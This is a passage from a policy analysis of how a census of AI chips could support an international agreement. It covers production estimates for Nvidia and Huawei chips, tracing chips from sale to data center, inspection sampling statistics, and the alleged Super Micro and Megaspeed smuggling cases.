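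This is practical only because so few companies make the main components. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), TSMC makes the processors and does the packaging for nearly all the leading chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. A verifier with access to those four companies' books could replace most of the estimates above with counts. The companies are based in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, so falsifying the total would require cooperation across several jurisdictions.

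### Chips made in China

Chinese designers increasingly rely on a different set of suppliers, and public estimates of their output are much worse. The largest is Huawei, whose Ascend 910B and newer 910C accounted for roughly 6 percent of the AI chips that the main designers shipped in 2025. Huawei doesn't report how many it makes. Epoch AI compares figures for 2025 from SemiAnalysis, the brokerage Bernstein, Bloomberg and the US Commerce Department before choosing its own:

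| Estimate for 2025 | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| Bloomberg | not given | about 300,000 | not given |
| US Commerce Department | not split | not split | 200,000 |
| Epoch AI | about 200,000 | about 600,000 | about 800,000 |

The frequently cited gap of about half comes from Bloomberg's figure for the 910C, which is 54 percent lower than SemiAnalysis's. SemiAnalysis's total is 15 percent higher than Bernstein's in chips but about 43 percent higher in computing power, because the two disagree about which chips Huawei made. This comparison uses Epoch AI's conversion rates, which put a 910C at about 0.77 H100-equivalents and a 910B at about 0.34.

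The forecasters may disagree partly because they counted different things. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department's low number covers only chips made entirely within China. Until export controls tightened, Huawei obtained processor dies from TSMC and memory from abroad. A chip that Huawei finished in 2025 could therefore contain a die that left a Taiwanese factory the year before. That chip would be included in a count of finished Ascends but missed in a count of Chinese wafers.

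Uncertainty about yield makes it harder to estimate how many dies were made in China. Even if the number of wafers is known, a yield range of 30 to 60 percent makes the high estimate of good dies twice the low one. A die also needs memory to become a usable AI chip. Huawei's 910B needs four memory stacks, so the 7 million stacks that Samsung reportedly shipped in December 2024 would be enough for 1.75 million chips. But other Chinese companies wanted memory too, and nobody has published how much Huawei got, so forecasters who assume it had a small stockpile will predict fewer chips.

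It is unclear how much each of these causes contributes, because the forecasters mostly haven't published their calculations. Epoch AI favors SemiAnalysis for its greater detail and estimates Huawei's 2025 output at 530,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 450,000 to 620,000. That range looks too narrow, since Bernstein's mix of chips works out to about 390,000 H100e, well below it. The data table carries a warning not to take the Huawei unit ranges too literally.

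Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, disclosed in its annual report that it produced 127,673 chips of all kinds in 2025 and sold 117,436. Epoch AI uses the revenue of each business line to estimate that about 7,200 of the chips sold were cheap ones for small devices, which leaves roughly 110,000 AI accelerators. The disclosure also shows that Cambricon made about 10,000 more chips than it sold, which revenue alone would not have shown.

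Smaller Chinese makers account for a larger share of the chips than of the computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the combined output of Huawei and nine other makers, including Cambricon, at about 904,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 560,000 to 1.1 million.

The unit figures behind that total add up to about 2.4 million chips. Almost half came from companies other than Huawei, but those chips supplied less than a quarter of the computing power. Epoch AI's database doesn't track most of these smaller makers, so about a million physical chips are missing from its count. The omission hardly changes the world total in H100e, but it would leave inspectors with many chips whose serial numbers match no production record.

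### Whether 5 percent accuracy is achievable

The accuracy required of the count depends on the agreement. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues for a simple deal in which each country destroys a fraction of its chips, because destruction is easier to check than how chips are used. Greenblatt expects intelligence agencies could probably estimate the other side's stock to within about 5 percent, which would be enough for a minimal version of the deal. He bases this partly on the view that nobody is likely to start hiding chips until fairly late, so ordinary business records will exist for most of them.

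One critic replied that public estimates vary too much to support this confidence, citing the gap between estimates for Huawei, and doubted that intelligence agencies would do better than independent researchers in the next few years. China might also reasonably distrust production records created and shared by American companies, and the United States might distrust China's. Uncounted chips matter more when an agreement requires deep cuts. If a country must destroy 90 percent of its chips but 5 percent escape the count, it keeps that 5 percent and a tenth of the rest. This leaves it with 14.5 percent of its original stock, which is 45 percent more chips than the deal intended.

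The evidence supports Greenblatt for some chips and the critic for others. The revenue method came within about 2 percent of Nvidia's disclosed total, and a verifier with access to serial numbers and supplier records should do better. Even a large error in the estimate of Chinese production would change the world total little. The lower end of ChinaTalk's range is about 340,000 H100e below its central estimate, which is less than 2 percent of 20 million.

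The same error is serious for China's own stock. ChinaTalk estimates that the country has about 1.8 million H100e, including legal imports and smuggled chips. Uncertainty about domestic production alone could make that total about 23 percent too high or 10 percent too low. Agencies may have secret sources that narrow the range, but public evidence gives no reason to assume they do. Greenblatt's 5 percent also refers to the chips each country controls, so it requires knowing where chips went as well as how many exist.

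Production records may be easier to trust for old chips than for new ones. Chinese auditors who doubted Nvidia's total could compare it with memory shipments from South Korea. American auditors could similarly use TSMC's and Samsung's sales records to work out the maximum number of Ascend chips that Huawei could have built from imported parts. They would have no such foreign records for a chip whose processor and memory both came from Chinese factories.

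## Tracing declared sales to an owner and a building

A production count gives the verifier the number of chips made but not their locations. To find them, investigators trace the chips from the factory through the companies that built them into servers, resold them and installed them. Most of the paperwork already exists, because companies need it for billing, customs, warranties and tax. But each company keeps only its own records, and without an agreement nobody has much reason to combine them.

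### From the maker's invoice to the serial number

Nvidia often sells to server manufacturers or distributors, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating chip ownership notes that Nvidia books the revenue when it delivers to these first customers. Nvidia's sales file may therefore name a company that never ran the chips. An investigator may need seven kinds of record to get from that file to a particular chip in a particular rack.

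| Step | Usual documents | Who holds them | How they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's sale | Invoice, shipping list, warranty file | Chip designer | The named customer only assembles servers |
| Server builder | Build record matching chips to servers | Server manufacturer | Later repairs put different chips in the server |
| Distributor | Resale invoice, customs entry | Distributor, customs offices | The invoice lists servers by model and quantity, without the chips inside |
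| Buyer | Purchase order, asset register | Owner, auditors, lenders | The buyer is a leasing company or a front |
| Site | Delivery receipt, hosting contract | Data center operator | The owner moves the servers after delivery |
| Rack | Inventory software, maintenance tickets | Operator's technicians | Technicians move equipment without updating the file |
| Serial number | Electronic reading from the chip | Whoever administers the server | The chip is off, or somebody has altered the software that reports the number |

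Suppose a maker sells 8,000 chips, mounted on 1,000 boards of eight, to a server builder. The boards the builder received should equal the boards it shipped in servers, plus those in stock, plus those it sent back. If it shipped 960, has 25 in stock and returned 5, 10 boards are missing. Investigators now have 80 chips to find and know which company to ask. They can do the same calculation for the distributor and the buyer. A shortfall found this way is much easier to investigate than one that appears only in national totals.

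The server builder's records matter most for identifying chips, because the paperwork covers chips before the servers are assembled and mostly covers servers afterwards. An investigator can trace a distributor's invoice for 40 servers to 320 particular chips only if the builder recorded which chips went into which server. Without that record, the investigator can still count the chips but can't identify them individually.

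Investigators should also trace in both directions. Looking for each chip on the maker's list will reveal which chips the register omits, and looking for the original sale of each chip on the register will reveal invented and copied serial numbers. Only the first search can lead to an undeclared building, but it depends on accurate paperwork, and sellers in smuggling cases have falsified theirs.

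### How far public tracing has got

Outsiders can't see most of these documents, so public researchers estimate who owns the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten count 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips (78 percent) as having a known owner. They attribute another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners.

The units are called chips, but the figures are in H100-equivalents (H100e), a measure of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which would be about 14.3 million of the 20.2 million H100e. Adding its estimates for CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and the AI developer xAI gives 15.7 million. The Chinese figure of 1.12 million also makes sense only as computing power. If it were a count of physical chips, Huawei's 2025 output would account for about 800,000 of them,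 leaving little room for several years of imports from Nvidia.

| Owner | Million H100e, end of 2025 | Main basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 | Nvidia's statements to investors, analysts' estimates, capital spending, and output of Google's and Amazon's own chips |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | Its published chip counts and power capacity |
| xAI | 0.55 | Estimated capacity of two sites near Memphis |
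| Chinese companies | 1.12 | Sales of chips designed for China, and estimates of Huawei's output |
| All others | 3.36 | What is left after subtracting the rest |

The "named owners" are therefore just seven companies. The Chinese entry has no named holder because Epoch AI has not broken it down by customer.

Even for the seven companies, these figures are estimates of what a trace would find. Nvidia tells investors that its largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among those customers using analysts' estimates, then checks Microsoft's and Meta's shares against their capital spending. It also allows for discounts. If large customers make up a share h of the market and pay a fraction d less than everyone else, they get (1 − hd)/(1 − d) times as many chips as their share of revenue suggests. With half the market and a discount of 5 to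 10 percent, they get about 3 to 6 percent more. The calculation uses no serial numbers, so the public data does not put any of the 15.7 million in the "traced" category.

Estimates of individual companies' shares can be far off. Meta announced in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 chips of the H100's generation that year, but the research firm Omdia later estimated that it bought 224,000. Meta never confirmed its total. Epoch AI also made a mistake in subtracting Oracle's chips, which inflated its "other" category by about 1 million H100e until April, according to its *Changelog* (2026). If Koopmanschap and Barten took their data before the correction, their 3.36 million is too high by that amount.

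The estimate for CoreWeave is better because the company has published more. It reported 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024, up by 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts in a year. The increase works out at 1,472 watts per added chip, including the chip's share of the server and network equipment. Epoch AI separately calculated 1,454 watts from server specifications. A verifier has a reason to believe a company's chip count and power capacity when they agree this closely. During 2025, CoreWeave published only its power capacity, so Epoch AI had to assume which chip models the company bought.

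Public knowledge of where chips are has improved since Koopmanschap and Barten wrote. Their figure of 15 percent of chips in identified facilities seems to come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which found about 2.5 million H100e at 13 large American sites when the world total was roughly 15 million. The same sites would hold about 12 percent of Koopmanschap and Barten's own total of 20.2 million. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the data center map now estimates that the map covers 46 percent of deployed computing power as of December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent.

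"Deployed" excludes chips not yet installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that roughly 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, but only 12 to 16 million were in operation. If the proportion is similar now, the mapped sites hold about 28 to 37 percent of all the computing power sold. The map also covers mainly American sites and, with some exceptions, only data centers that opened in 2024 or later. It is most likely to miss chips installed in older buildings in 2022 and 2023, which an inventory of existing chips has to include.

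Other public lists have similar weaknesses. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that they rely on permits, news reports and what companies choose to announce, and that their accuracy varies.

### Why an owner is not an address

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not cover where chips are located, and notes that American cloud companies commonly build data centers abroad. If a company owns 2 million chips at 60 sites in 15 countries, a verifier with a perfect ownership record still cannot tell how many chips belong in each country's register.

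The owner may also be the wrong party to ask. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Meta owns a large fleet but rents more from Google and CoreWeave, and Microsoft rents capacity from smaller companies and passes it on to its own customers. Outside investors own part of xAI's Colossus 2 data center. An investigator might face an investor, a landlord, an operator and a tenant for the same rack, and only the operator is sure to know what is in it. The simplest rule would be to require operators to declare the chips, then check their lists against the owners' accounts.

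A large part of the stock may not yet have reached a data center. Epoch AI estimates that 4 to 8 million H100e, or 20 to 40 percent of the total, had been sold but were not yet in operation at the end of 2025. The range is rough because it rests on an assumed delay of three to six months between sale and operation. CoreWeave alone probably had about 79,000 chips waiting for power at that point, out of some 520,000. Nvidia also attributes sales to the expected final owner while the chips are still with a server builder. Inspectors who visited every data center in the world on the cut-off date could therefore miss millions of lawful, documented chips in server factories, warehouses and trucks. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows 120 days for consolidation, which would give many of these chips time to arrive.

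### Large companies and everyone else

Cloud companies are easy to trace because they are few and leave many records. Shareholders expect to see their capital spending, lenders want lists of their equipment, and suppliers describe these customers to their own investors. Negotiating with Microsoft alone could cover more computing power than Epoch AI's data show for all of China.

The 3.36 million H100e in the "other" category will take far more work to trace. Many belong to dozens of smaller cloud companies, known as neoclouds. National projects that Nvidia calls "sovereign AI" brought in 15 percent of its data center revenue in 2025, often through private firms, some of which are neoclouds. Tesla, which is also in this category, reported 120,000 H100e for training. CoreWeave has cited an estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If that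 holds for computing power, those 15 firms together own less than 0.85 million H100e, and at least 2.5 million must belong to owners that are smaller or in other regions. Epoch AI assumes that smuggled chips were first sold to companies in this category, so some of the apparent owners may no longer have their chips.

A verifier can't ignore small holdings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes large, decentralized collections of chips, along with hidden data centers, among the things a verifier must rule out. If the average small owner had 500 H100e, the "other" category would contain more than 6,700 owners, each with its own invoices and its own rules for how long to keep them.

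Universities are likely to be cooperative but disorganized. Different laboratories may buy servers through different resellers and grants, and the central administration may have no list of chips. Under the draft agreement's threshold, five eight-chip H100 servers in one machine room make a covered cluster of 40 chips. If the same servers are in five departments across a city and nobody links them, none has to go on the register. Census takers would have to ask the university how it uses the servers before they could say whether they were missing.

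Classified programs may have excellent records but refuse to show them. Some of their chips will appear in the sales files of ordinary companies, because a contractor bought them or because a cloud company runs a secret data center for its government. In the second case, the company can declare the correct total but leave out the secret building. The verifier would then find fewer chips at the declared sites than the company bought.

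### Counting, sampling and checking the label

Once inspectors have used the records to locate a rack, they can count the servers and sample the chips inside them. Counting every server is feasible even for a large country. Five million chips, at eight per server, would fill 625,000 servers. If each inspector could scan the labels on 200 servers a day, 100 inspectors would finish in about a month. Nvidia's newer systems hold 72 chips in a rack, which should make the count quicker.

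Suppose a fraction p of the chips on a list are missing or fake, and inspectors pick n chips at random. Each pick has a chance of 1 − p of being in order, so the chance that all n are in order is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one problem is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To find the sample size for a chosen P, the inspectors rearrange this as n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p). For a 95 percent chance, the formula gives 299 checks if 1 percent of the chips are missing and about 3,000 if 0.1 percent are, so 3 / p is close enough for planning at that level.

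If the share of missing chips is fixed, the size of the stock hardly affects how many checks inspectors need. A site missing 10 of its 1,000 chips requires 258 checks, and a country missing 50,000 of its 5 million requires 299. But verifiers usually worry about a certain number of hidden chips, and a fixed number is harder to detect in a larger stock. In a stock of 5 million, inspectors would need about 1,500 checks to detect 10,000 missing chips and about 850,000 to detect 16, the draft agreement's threshold. Sampling can therefore reveal that a data center's worth of chips is missing, but it is nearly useless for detecting the loss of 16 chips, or two servers' worth.

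Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on security hardware for AI chips, apply the formula to newly made devices. If an attacker slips 1,000 compromised chips into production and inspectors test one finished chip in every thousand, the inspectors have a 63 percent chance of testing at least one of them. (Their footnote labels the formula as the chance of testing none.)

These results hold only if the inspectors draw the sample at random from a complete list, which in practice means the maker's list of chips sold into the country. If they draw it from the owner's declaration, they cannot select a chip that the owner left off, and even 300 perfect checks would not detect the omission.

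The formula also assumes that each check is independent of the others, but inspectors will be tempted to save travel by checking many chips at a few sites. If one of 100 equally sized data centers had lost all its chips, a random sample of 300 chips from the whole list would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. Checking 30 chips at each of 10 randomly chosen data centers would also take 300 checks, but would have only a 10 percent chance of including the empty data center.

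The figure of 300 checks also depends on inspectors recognizing every fake they examine, and on the owner having no time to fetch a chip from elsewhere after learning which one the inspectors want. If inspectors recognize only half the fakes, they need about 600 checks.

Honest mistakes can look like cheating. If 0.5 percent of an honest owner's records are wrong because technicians swapped parts, a sample of 300 has a 78 percent chance of including at least one mismatch. A single missing chip is therefore a reason to look further, but poor evidence of cheating. A sample this size also gives only a rough estimate of how many chips are missing. If 3 of the 300 are missing, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.9 percent, or 10,000 to 145,000 chips in a stock of 5 million.

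Even if every serial number matches, an owner could have put the labels of fast chips on slow ones and kept the fast chips elsewhere. Inspectors can guard against this by timing a standard calculation on the chip. An H20 has about 15 percent of an H100's computing power, so it could not pass for one in a demanding test. Measuring the power use of a whole hall provides a rougher check. At CoreWeave's 1,472 watts per chip, 10,000 H100s running at full load should draw nearly 15 megawatts. A power meter would show if half were dummies, but ordinary variation in power use would hide a difference of 1 percent.

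### Lawful exports that become hard to follow

Some legally sold chips are still hard to account for. Nvidia designed three models, the A800, H800 and H20, to fit US export limits and sold them openly in China. In the *Methodology* for its sales estimates, Epoch AI puts these chips at around 15 percent of Nvidia's sales while their export was legal, from late 2022 to October 2023 and from about February 2024 to April 2025. Its central estimate for all official Nvidia sales to China since 2022 is 400,000 H100e.

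For these chips, Nvidia or its distributors should know the first Chinese buyer, but no one has to send them any later documents. A chip's model doesn't prove where it went, either. In the last quarter of H20 sales, for example, Nvidia sold about $500 million worth to a customer outside China.

Sales of the H200 could make this group much larger. The January 2026 rule would allow sales of up to roughly 890,000. The H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same peak speed, so that many would more than triple China's official stock of Nvidia computing power. By the end of its fiscal quarter in January 2026, Nvidia had received licenses but had not shipped any H200s under them. The verifier should record the number of chips Nvidia delivered rather than the number licensed.

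IAPS concluded that nobody could verify who uses exported H200s. That is a serious objection to relying on promises about their use, but it matters less for an inventory, because the American side can ask China to present an H20 even if it never learns what the chip computed in 2024. If Nvidia's files list 100,000 H20s going to one importer and the Chinese register contains 92,000 of their serial numbers, China has to explain the other 8,000. Each lawful export gives the verifier a serial number to look for, but it won't have one for an Ascend chip that Huawei sold in China unless China supplies the record.

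Slow chips can also take up a surprising amount of the inspectors' time, because the draft agreement's threshold counts memory as well as computing power. An H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for the standard H100, so fourteen H20s would exceed the memory limit even though they have only about as much computing power as two H100s.

### How complete a census could be

Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips using makers' records and any government registries. They expect it could reach "very high coverage relatively easily". A small number of multinational companies own most of the chips and keep them in a limited number of large data centers, and export controls already require many of these companies to keep records. Aarne and Petrie would set a low threshold for registration, since adding a chip to a list takes little effort and makes it easier to impose further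 checks later.

Aarne and Petrie also doubt that a census could be complete. Governments can press companies under their jurisdiction to falsify records, and nobody can conclusively prove that a state has no secret data center. They think the missing computing power could still fall to a level comparable with other marginal sources, such as gaming chips, but they don't estimate that level.

The worry about falsified records is stronger for some chips than others. Nvidia and its largest customers are American, so China might suspect the US government of influencing both the seller's and the buyer's records. Many server builders are Taiwanese, which makes their build records a valuable outside check. Google both designs and uses its TPUs, which account for almost 4 million of its roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Their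 ownership is easy to establish, but outside evidence of their number has to come from Broadcom and the factories. For Huawei's chips, the maker, distributors and buyers may all answer to the Chinese government.

The ownership figures support Aarne and Petrie's optimism about coverage, though high coverage can still miss many chips. A census that found 99 percent of the seven named companies' computing power and 80 percent of everyone else's, including China's, would cover about 95 percent of the 20.2 million H100e and miss about 1.05 million. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect on the order of a million to remain unaccounted for after further tracing, but they offer this as a judgment without a calculation. In the example, about 85 percent of the missing computing power belongs to Chinese companies and small owners, so extra inspectors at the largest American data centers would do little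 to find it.

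## Diverted and smuggled chips

Some of the chips a census missed would be in China, taken there in violation of US export law. The US Commerce Department put export controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022, tightened them a year later and extended them to the H20 in April 2025. Chinese companies are generally still allowed to rent chips in other countries, so estimates of smuggling cover only hardware that physically entered China.

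Neither the makers' sales records nor the chips' current holders are likely to reveal smuggling, so the evidence comes mostly from criminal cases and investigative reporting. Researchers extrapolate from these to estimate undetected smuggling. The most detailed attempt, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled through the end of 2025, or about a third of China's computing power, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

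### How chips leave the declared chain

The large cases mostly involve a buyer outside China whose business makes an order for AI servers look normal. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) traces one such route. The manufacturer often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them through its facilities in Taiwan to a customer in Southeast Asia. Brokers allegedly moved them on to buyers in China after that delivery, so the documents up to that point could all be genuine.

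A cloud company with overseas data centers can serve the same purpose, since it has a reason to import thousands of servers. Small resellers handle far fewer. In reports collected by Epoch AI, The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors of banned chips in July 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 stores a month later. One vendor told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time.

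Two of the 12 cases in Epoch AI's table, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about 89 percent of the computing power allegedly diverted. This may be because large diversions leave more evidence for investigators. A big importer files customs declarations, rents data center halls and needs electricity.

### What exposed the Super Micro shipments

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers to China. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a Super Micro co-founder; Ruei-Tsang Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside contractor. Prosecutors referred to the alleged front buyer only as "Company-1". Bloomberg's sources identified it as OBON, a Bangkok company, and named the Chinese technology group Alibaba as one of several end customers, according to The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled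 to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026). Alibaba denied any involvement, and US authorities had not publicly accused OBON or Alibaba when the story appeared in May.

Fast growth was an early warning. Company-1 brought Super Micro nearly $100 million of revenue in the quarter that ended in June 2024. Super Micro audited Company-1 that October and paused shipments to it. Customs records show that OBON's imports under the trade code for AI servers fell steeply around the time of the pause, recovered in 2025 and rose in April and May, just before the United States planned to require permits for chip sales to Thailand. Bloomberg took these figures from Big Trade Data, a platform that compiles import records, so an outsider could have seen the pattern without a warrant. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, also uses trade and shipping records.

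In-person visits worked less well. When Super Micro ordered another review in August 2025, Sun allegedly staged dummy servers in warehouses beforehand, and Company-1 allegedly paid for an auditor's entertainment away from the site. Several days later, BIS asked for a hold on all shipments to the customer.

A simpler test, checking electricity bills, might have worked sooner. Prosecutors allege that Company-1 could not store or use the quantities it was buying. Epoch AI converts $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips. At CoreWeave's 1,472 watts per chip, they would need nearly 118 megawatts, and more if half were Blackwells, as Epoch AI assumes. OBON had announced a small data center in Bangkok. An investigator could have compared its electricity bills with the power 80,000 chips would need, without opening any servers.

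Even so, the investigation took a long time. The scheme began around October 2023, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026), almost two years before the BIS hold and nearly two and a half before the charges. A verifier could use old criminal cases within the draft agreement's 120 days, but new ones would probably take too long.

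### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, attracted suspicion because it had imported more chips than Nvidia could find at the company's sites. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 chips, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia cataloged the equivalent of about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI estimates that the missing 50,000 have a combined computing power of about 111,000 H100e, assuming 80 percent of them are B200s, a Blackwell model.

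Some of the gap may have an innocent explanation. In December 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not give a number (Stanciuc 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). The import and inventory figures may also cover different dates. Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025. If the 136,000 includes them and Nvidia counted earlier, those chips were never missing, and the gap shrinks to about 32,500. A verifier would have to compare imports and inventories as of the same day.

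Other details make Nvidia's count harder to trust. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia also gave US officials a figure for its partners' chip sales to Megaspeed that was 50,000 too low. Stanciuc reports this error separately from the gap at the sites, but the two numbers are suspiciously similar. If they concern the same chips, that would explain how Nvidia could say in November 2025 that its checks had found everything in place, since it would have been checking the sites against a list that already left those chips out.

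EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) reports that US officials asked for Nvidia's sales records on Megaspeed in May 2025. Nvidia banned sales to the company in June, but the GB300s arrived five months later. Nvidia says the ban remains in force and that the Commerce Department has since allowed Nvidia to send Megaspeed parts and replacements. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation.

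Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census could resolve the dispute over Megaspeed's chips if the firm lists serial numbers and lets outsiders match them with the makers' sales records. A total alone would be of very little help, because the dispute is partly about how many chips Megaspeed bought.

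### Allegation and proof

On December 8, 2026, prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the charges from March. It adds Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman who allegedly financed servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated the servers' shipment to China. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) describes diversion "on behalf of Megaspeed and its Customers".

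Super Micro says it blocked Megaspeed in February 2025. Farrell (2026), in *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*, reports that prosecutors allege Liaw then had a broker use a Japanese front company to buy more than 1,000 servers, some with Blackwell chips, and ship them to Megaspeed. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) describes a text in which Liaw allegedly told the broker that Megaspeed was the real buyer. The invoice would have named a Japanese customer, so private messages matter more than shipping papers for identifying the buyer in this case.

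Sun is the only person convicted in the case so far. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, covering conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The plea is strong evidence that a scheme existed, but it does not establish how many chips were involved. Prosecutors value the servers that went to Company-1 at $2.5 billion and allege that most of them continued to China. They specifically allege that $510 million worth arrived there, in shipments from April and May 2025. At Epoch AI's conversion rate, that is about 16,000 of the 80,000 chips.

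| Case | Allegation | What has firmer support | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro and Company-1 | $2.5 billion of servers sent to a front buyer, most of them for China | Sun's guilty plea | How many reached China, and who has them |
| Megaspeed | Shao bought servers for the company and its customers and sent them to China | Import records and Nvidia's site count | Whether 50,000 chips are really missing |
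| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s diverted | A plea deal indicating that they reached China | Who has them now |

Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, while Chang and Shao are fugitives, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Prosecutors have charged neither Super Micro nor Megaspeed. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and Super Micro blames "three rogue individuals".

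A verifier can ask where a server is on weaker evidence than a criminal conviction requires. But it should record the standard of evidence each inventory entry meets, because a government that disputes an indictment will also dispute an inventory based on it.

New cases are still emerging. *64 Nvidia B300 servers routed through Japan for smuggling into China* (Morales, 2026) describes Taiwanese indictments in which the authorities stopped 56 of the 64 servers because of problems with the documents, but 74 servers in all still reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. At eight chips each, they would hold about 7,300 chips, though researchers could have already counted some of these as part of a scheme with another name.

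### Estimating the total from known cases

Epoch AI estimates chip smuggling into China in two ways, from the chips that left legitimate supply chains and from the Chinese market for them. The first model starts with a table of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025 that add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The Super Micro case accounts for about 141,000 H100e, the Megaspeed case for 111,000, and the other ten cases together for about 28,000.

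The model then lowers that figure for chips that never reached China and for inaccurate reports, and raises it for smuggling that nobody detected. Roughly:

smuggled total = alleged H100e × share that reached China × accuracy of the reports ÷ share detected

Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of Super Micro's $2.5 billion in servers went to China. For Megaspeed, it assumes a range of zero to 50,000 chips. The midpoints are about 106,000 H100e for Super Micro and 55,000 for Megaspeed, and the smaller cases bring the total to around 190,000. Multiplying this by 80 percent, Epoch AI's median for the accuracy of reports, gives about 150,000. Dividing by a detection rate of 25 percent then gives roughly 600,000. The full model, which draws thousands of random values for each input and also discounts the smaller cases, has a median of about 530,000.

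The estimate of smuggled chips depends mostly on the detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI bases its median of about 25 percent partly on the detection rates it cites for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). It expects a higher rate than for drug smuggling because a caught offender's accounts can expose years of earlier deals. The report gives the plausible range as 10 to 80 percent in the main text but 10 to 60 percent in a note.

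The table below scales the diversion-side estimate of 530,000 to other detection rates. The last column combines the result with the resale-side median of 700,000, which does not depend on the detection rate. Epoch AI gives more weight to the diversion side, so it makes up 60 percent of the combined estimate.

| Assumed detection rate | Diversion side alone, H100e | Rough blend of both sides, H100e |
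|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.3 million | 1.1 million |
| 25 percent | 530,000 | 600,000 |
| 60 percent | 220,000 | 410,000 |
| 80 percent | 170,000 | 380,000 |

At 25 percent, the blended figure is lower than the published 660,000 because Epoch AI averages whole distributions, whose long upper tails raise the median. The other blended figures are probably a little low for the same reason.

Using a single detection rate also obscures differences between large and small operations. Suppose investigators have found 60 percent of the computing power moved by schemes on the scale of Super Micro and Megaspeed, but only 10 percent of what small operators moved. With the same discounts as before, the total drops from about 600,000 to 440,000 H100e. That is well inside Epoch AI's range, but half of it would come from small operators instead of 15 percent. The split matters to a verifier trying to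 find the chips, because hundreds of small intermediaries are much harder to investigate than a few large ones.

### Estimating it from the market in China

The resale-side model estimates how many chips the Chinese gray market could have sold, regardless of how they left the supply chain. It multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells in a year, then scales up the result to include chips that bypass the market because the final user arranged the import.

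For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that between 38 and 150 vendors sold smuggled chips, following an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It assumes each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips that year. If both ranges are lognormal, the medians are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips per vendor, for a total of 120,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through intermediaries, and dividing by that share raises the total to about 146,000.

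That calculation is sensitive to a few giant sellers. On the same curve, the largest sellers pull the average to about 2,700 chips per vendor, far above the median, and using that average raises the total to about 247,000 chips. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of AI chips entered China between April and July 2025, and that one reseller, Gate of the Era, handled about $400 million of them. Epoch AI raises its ceiling for vendors' sales in those months to account for such operations.

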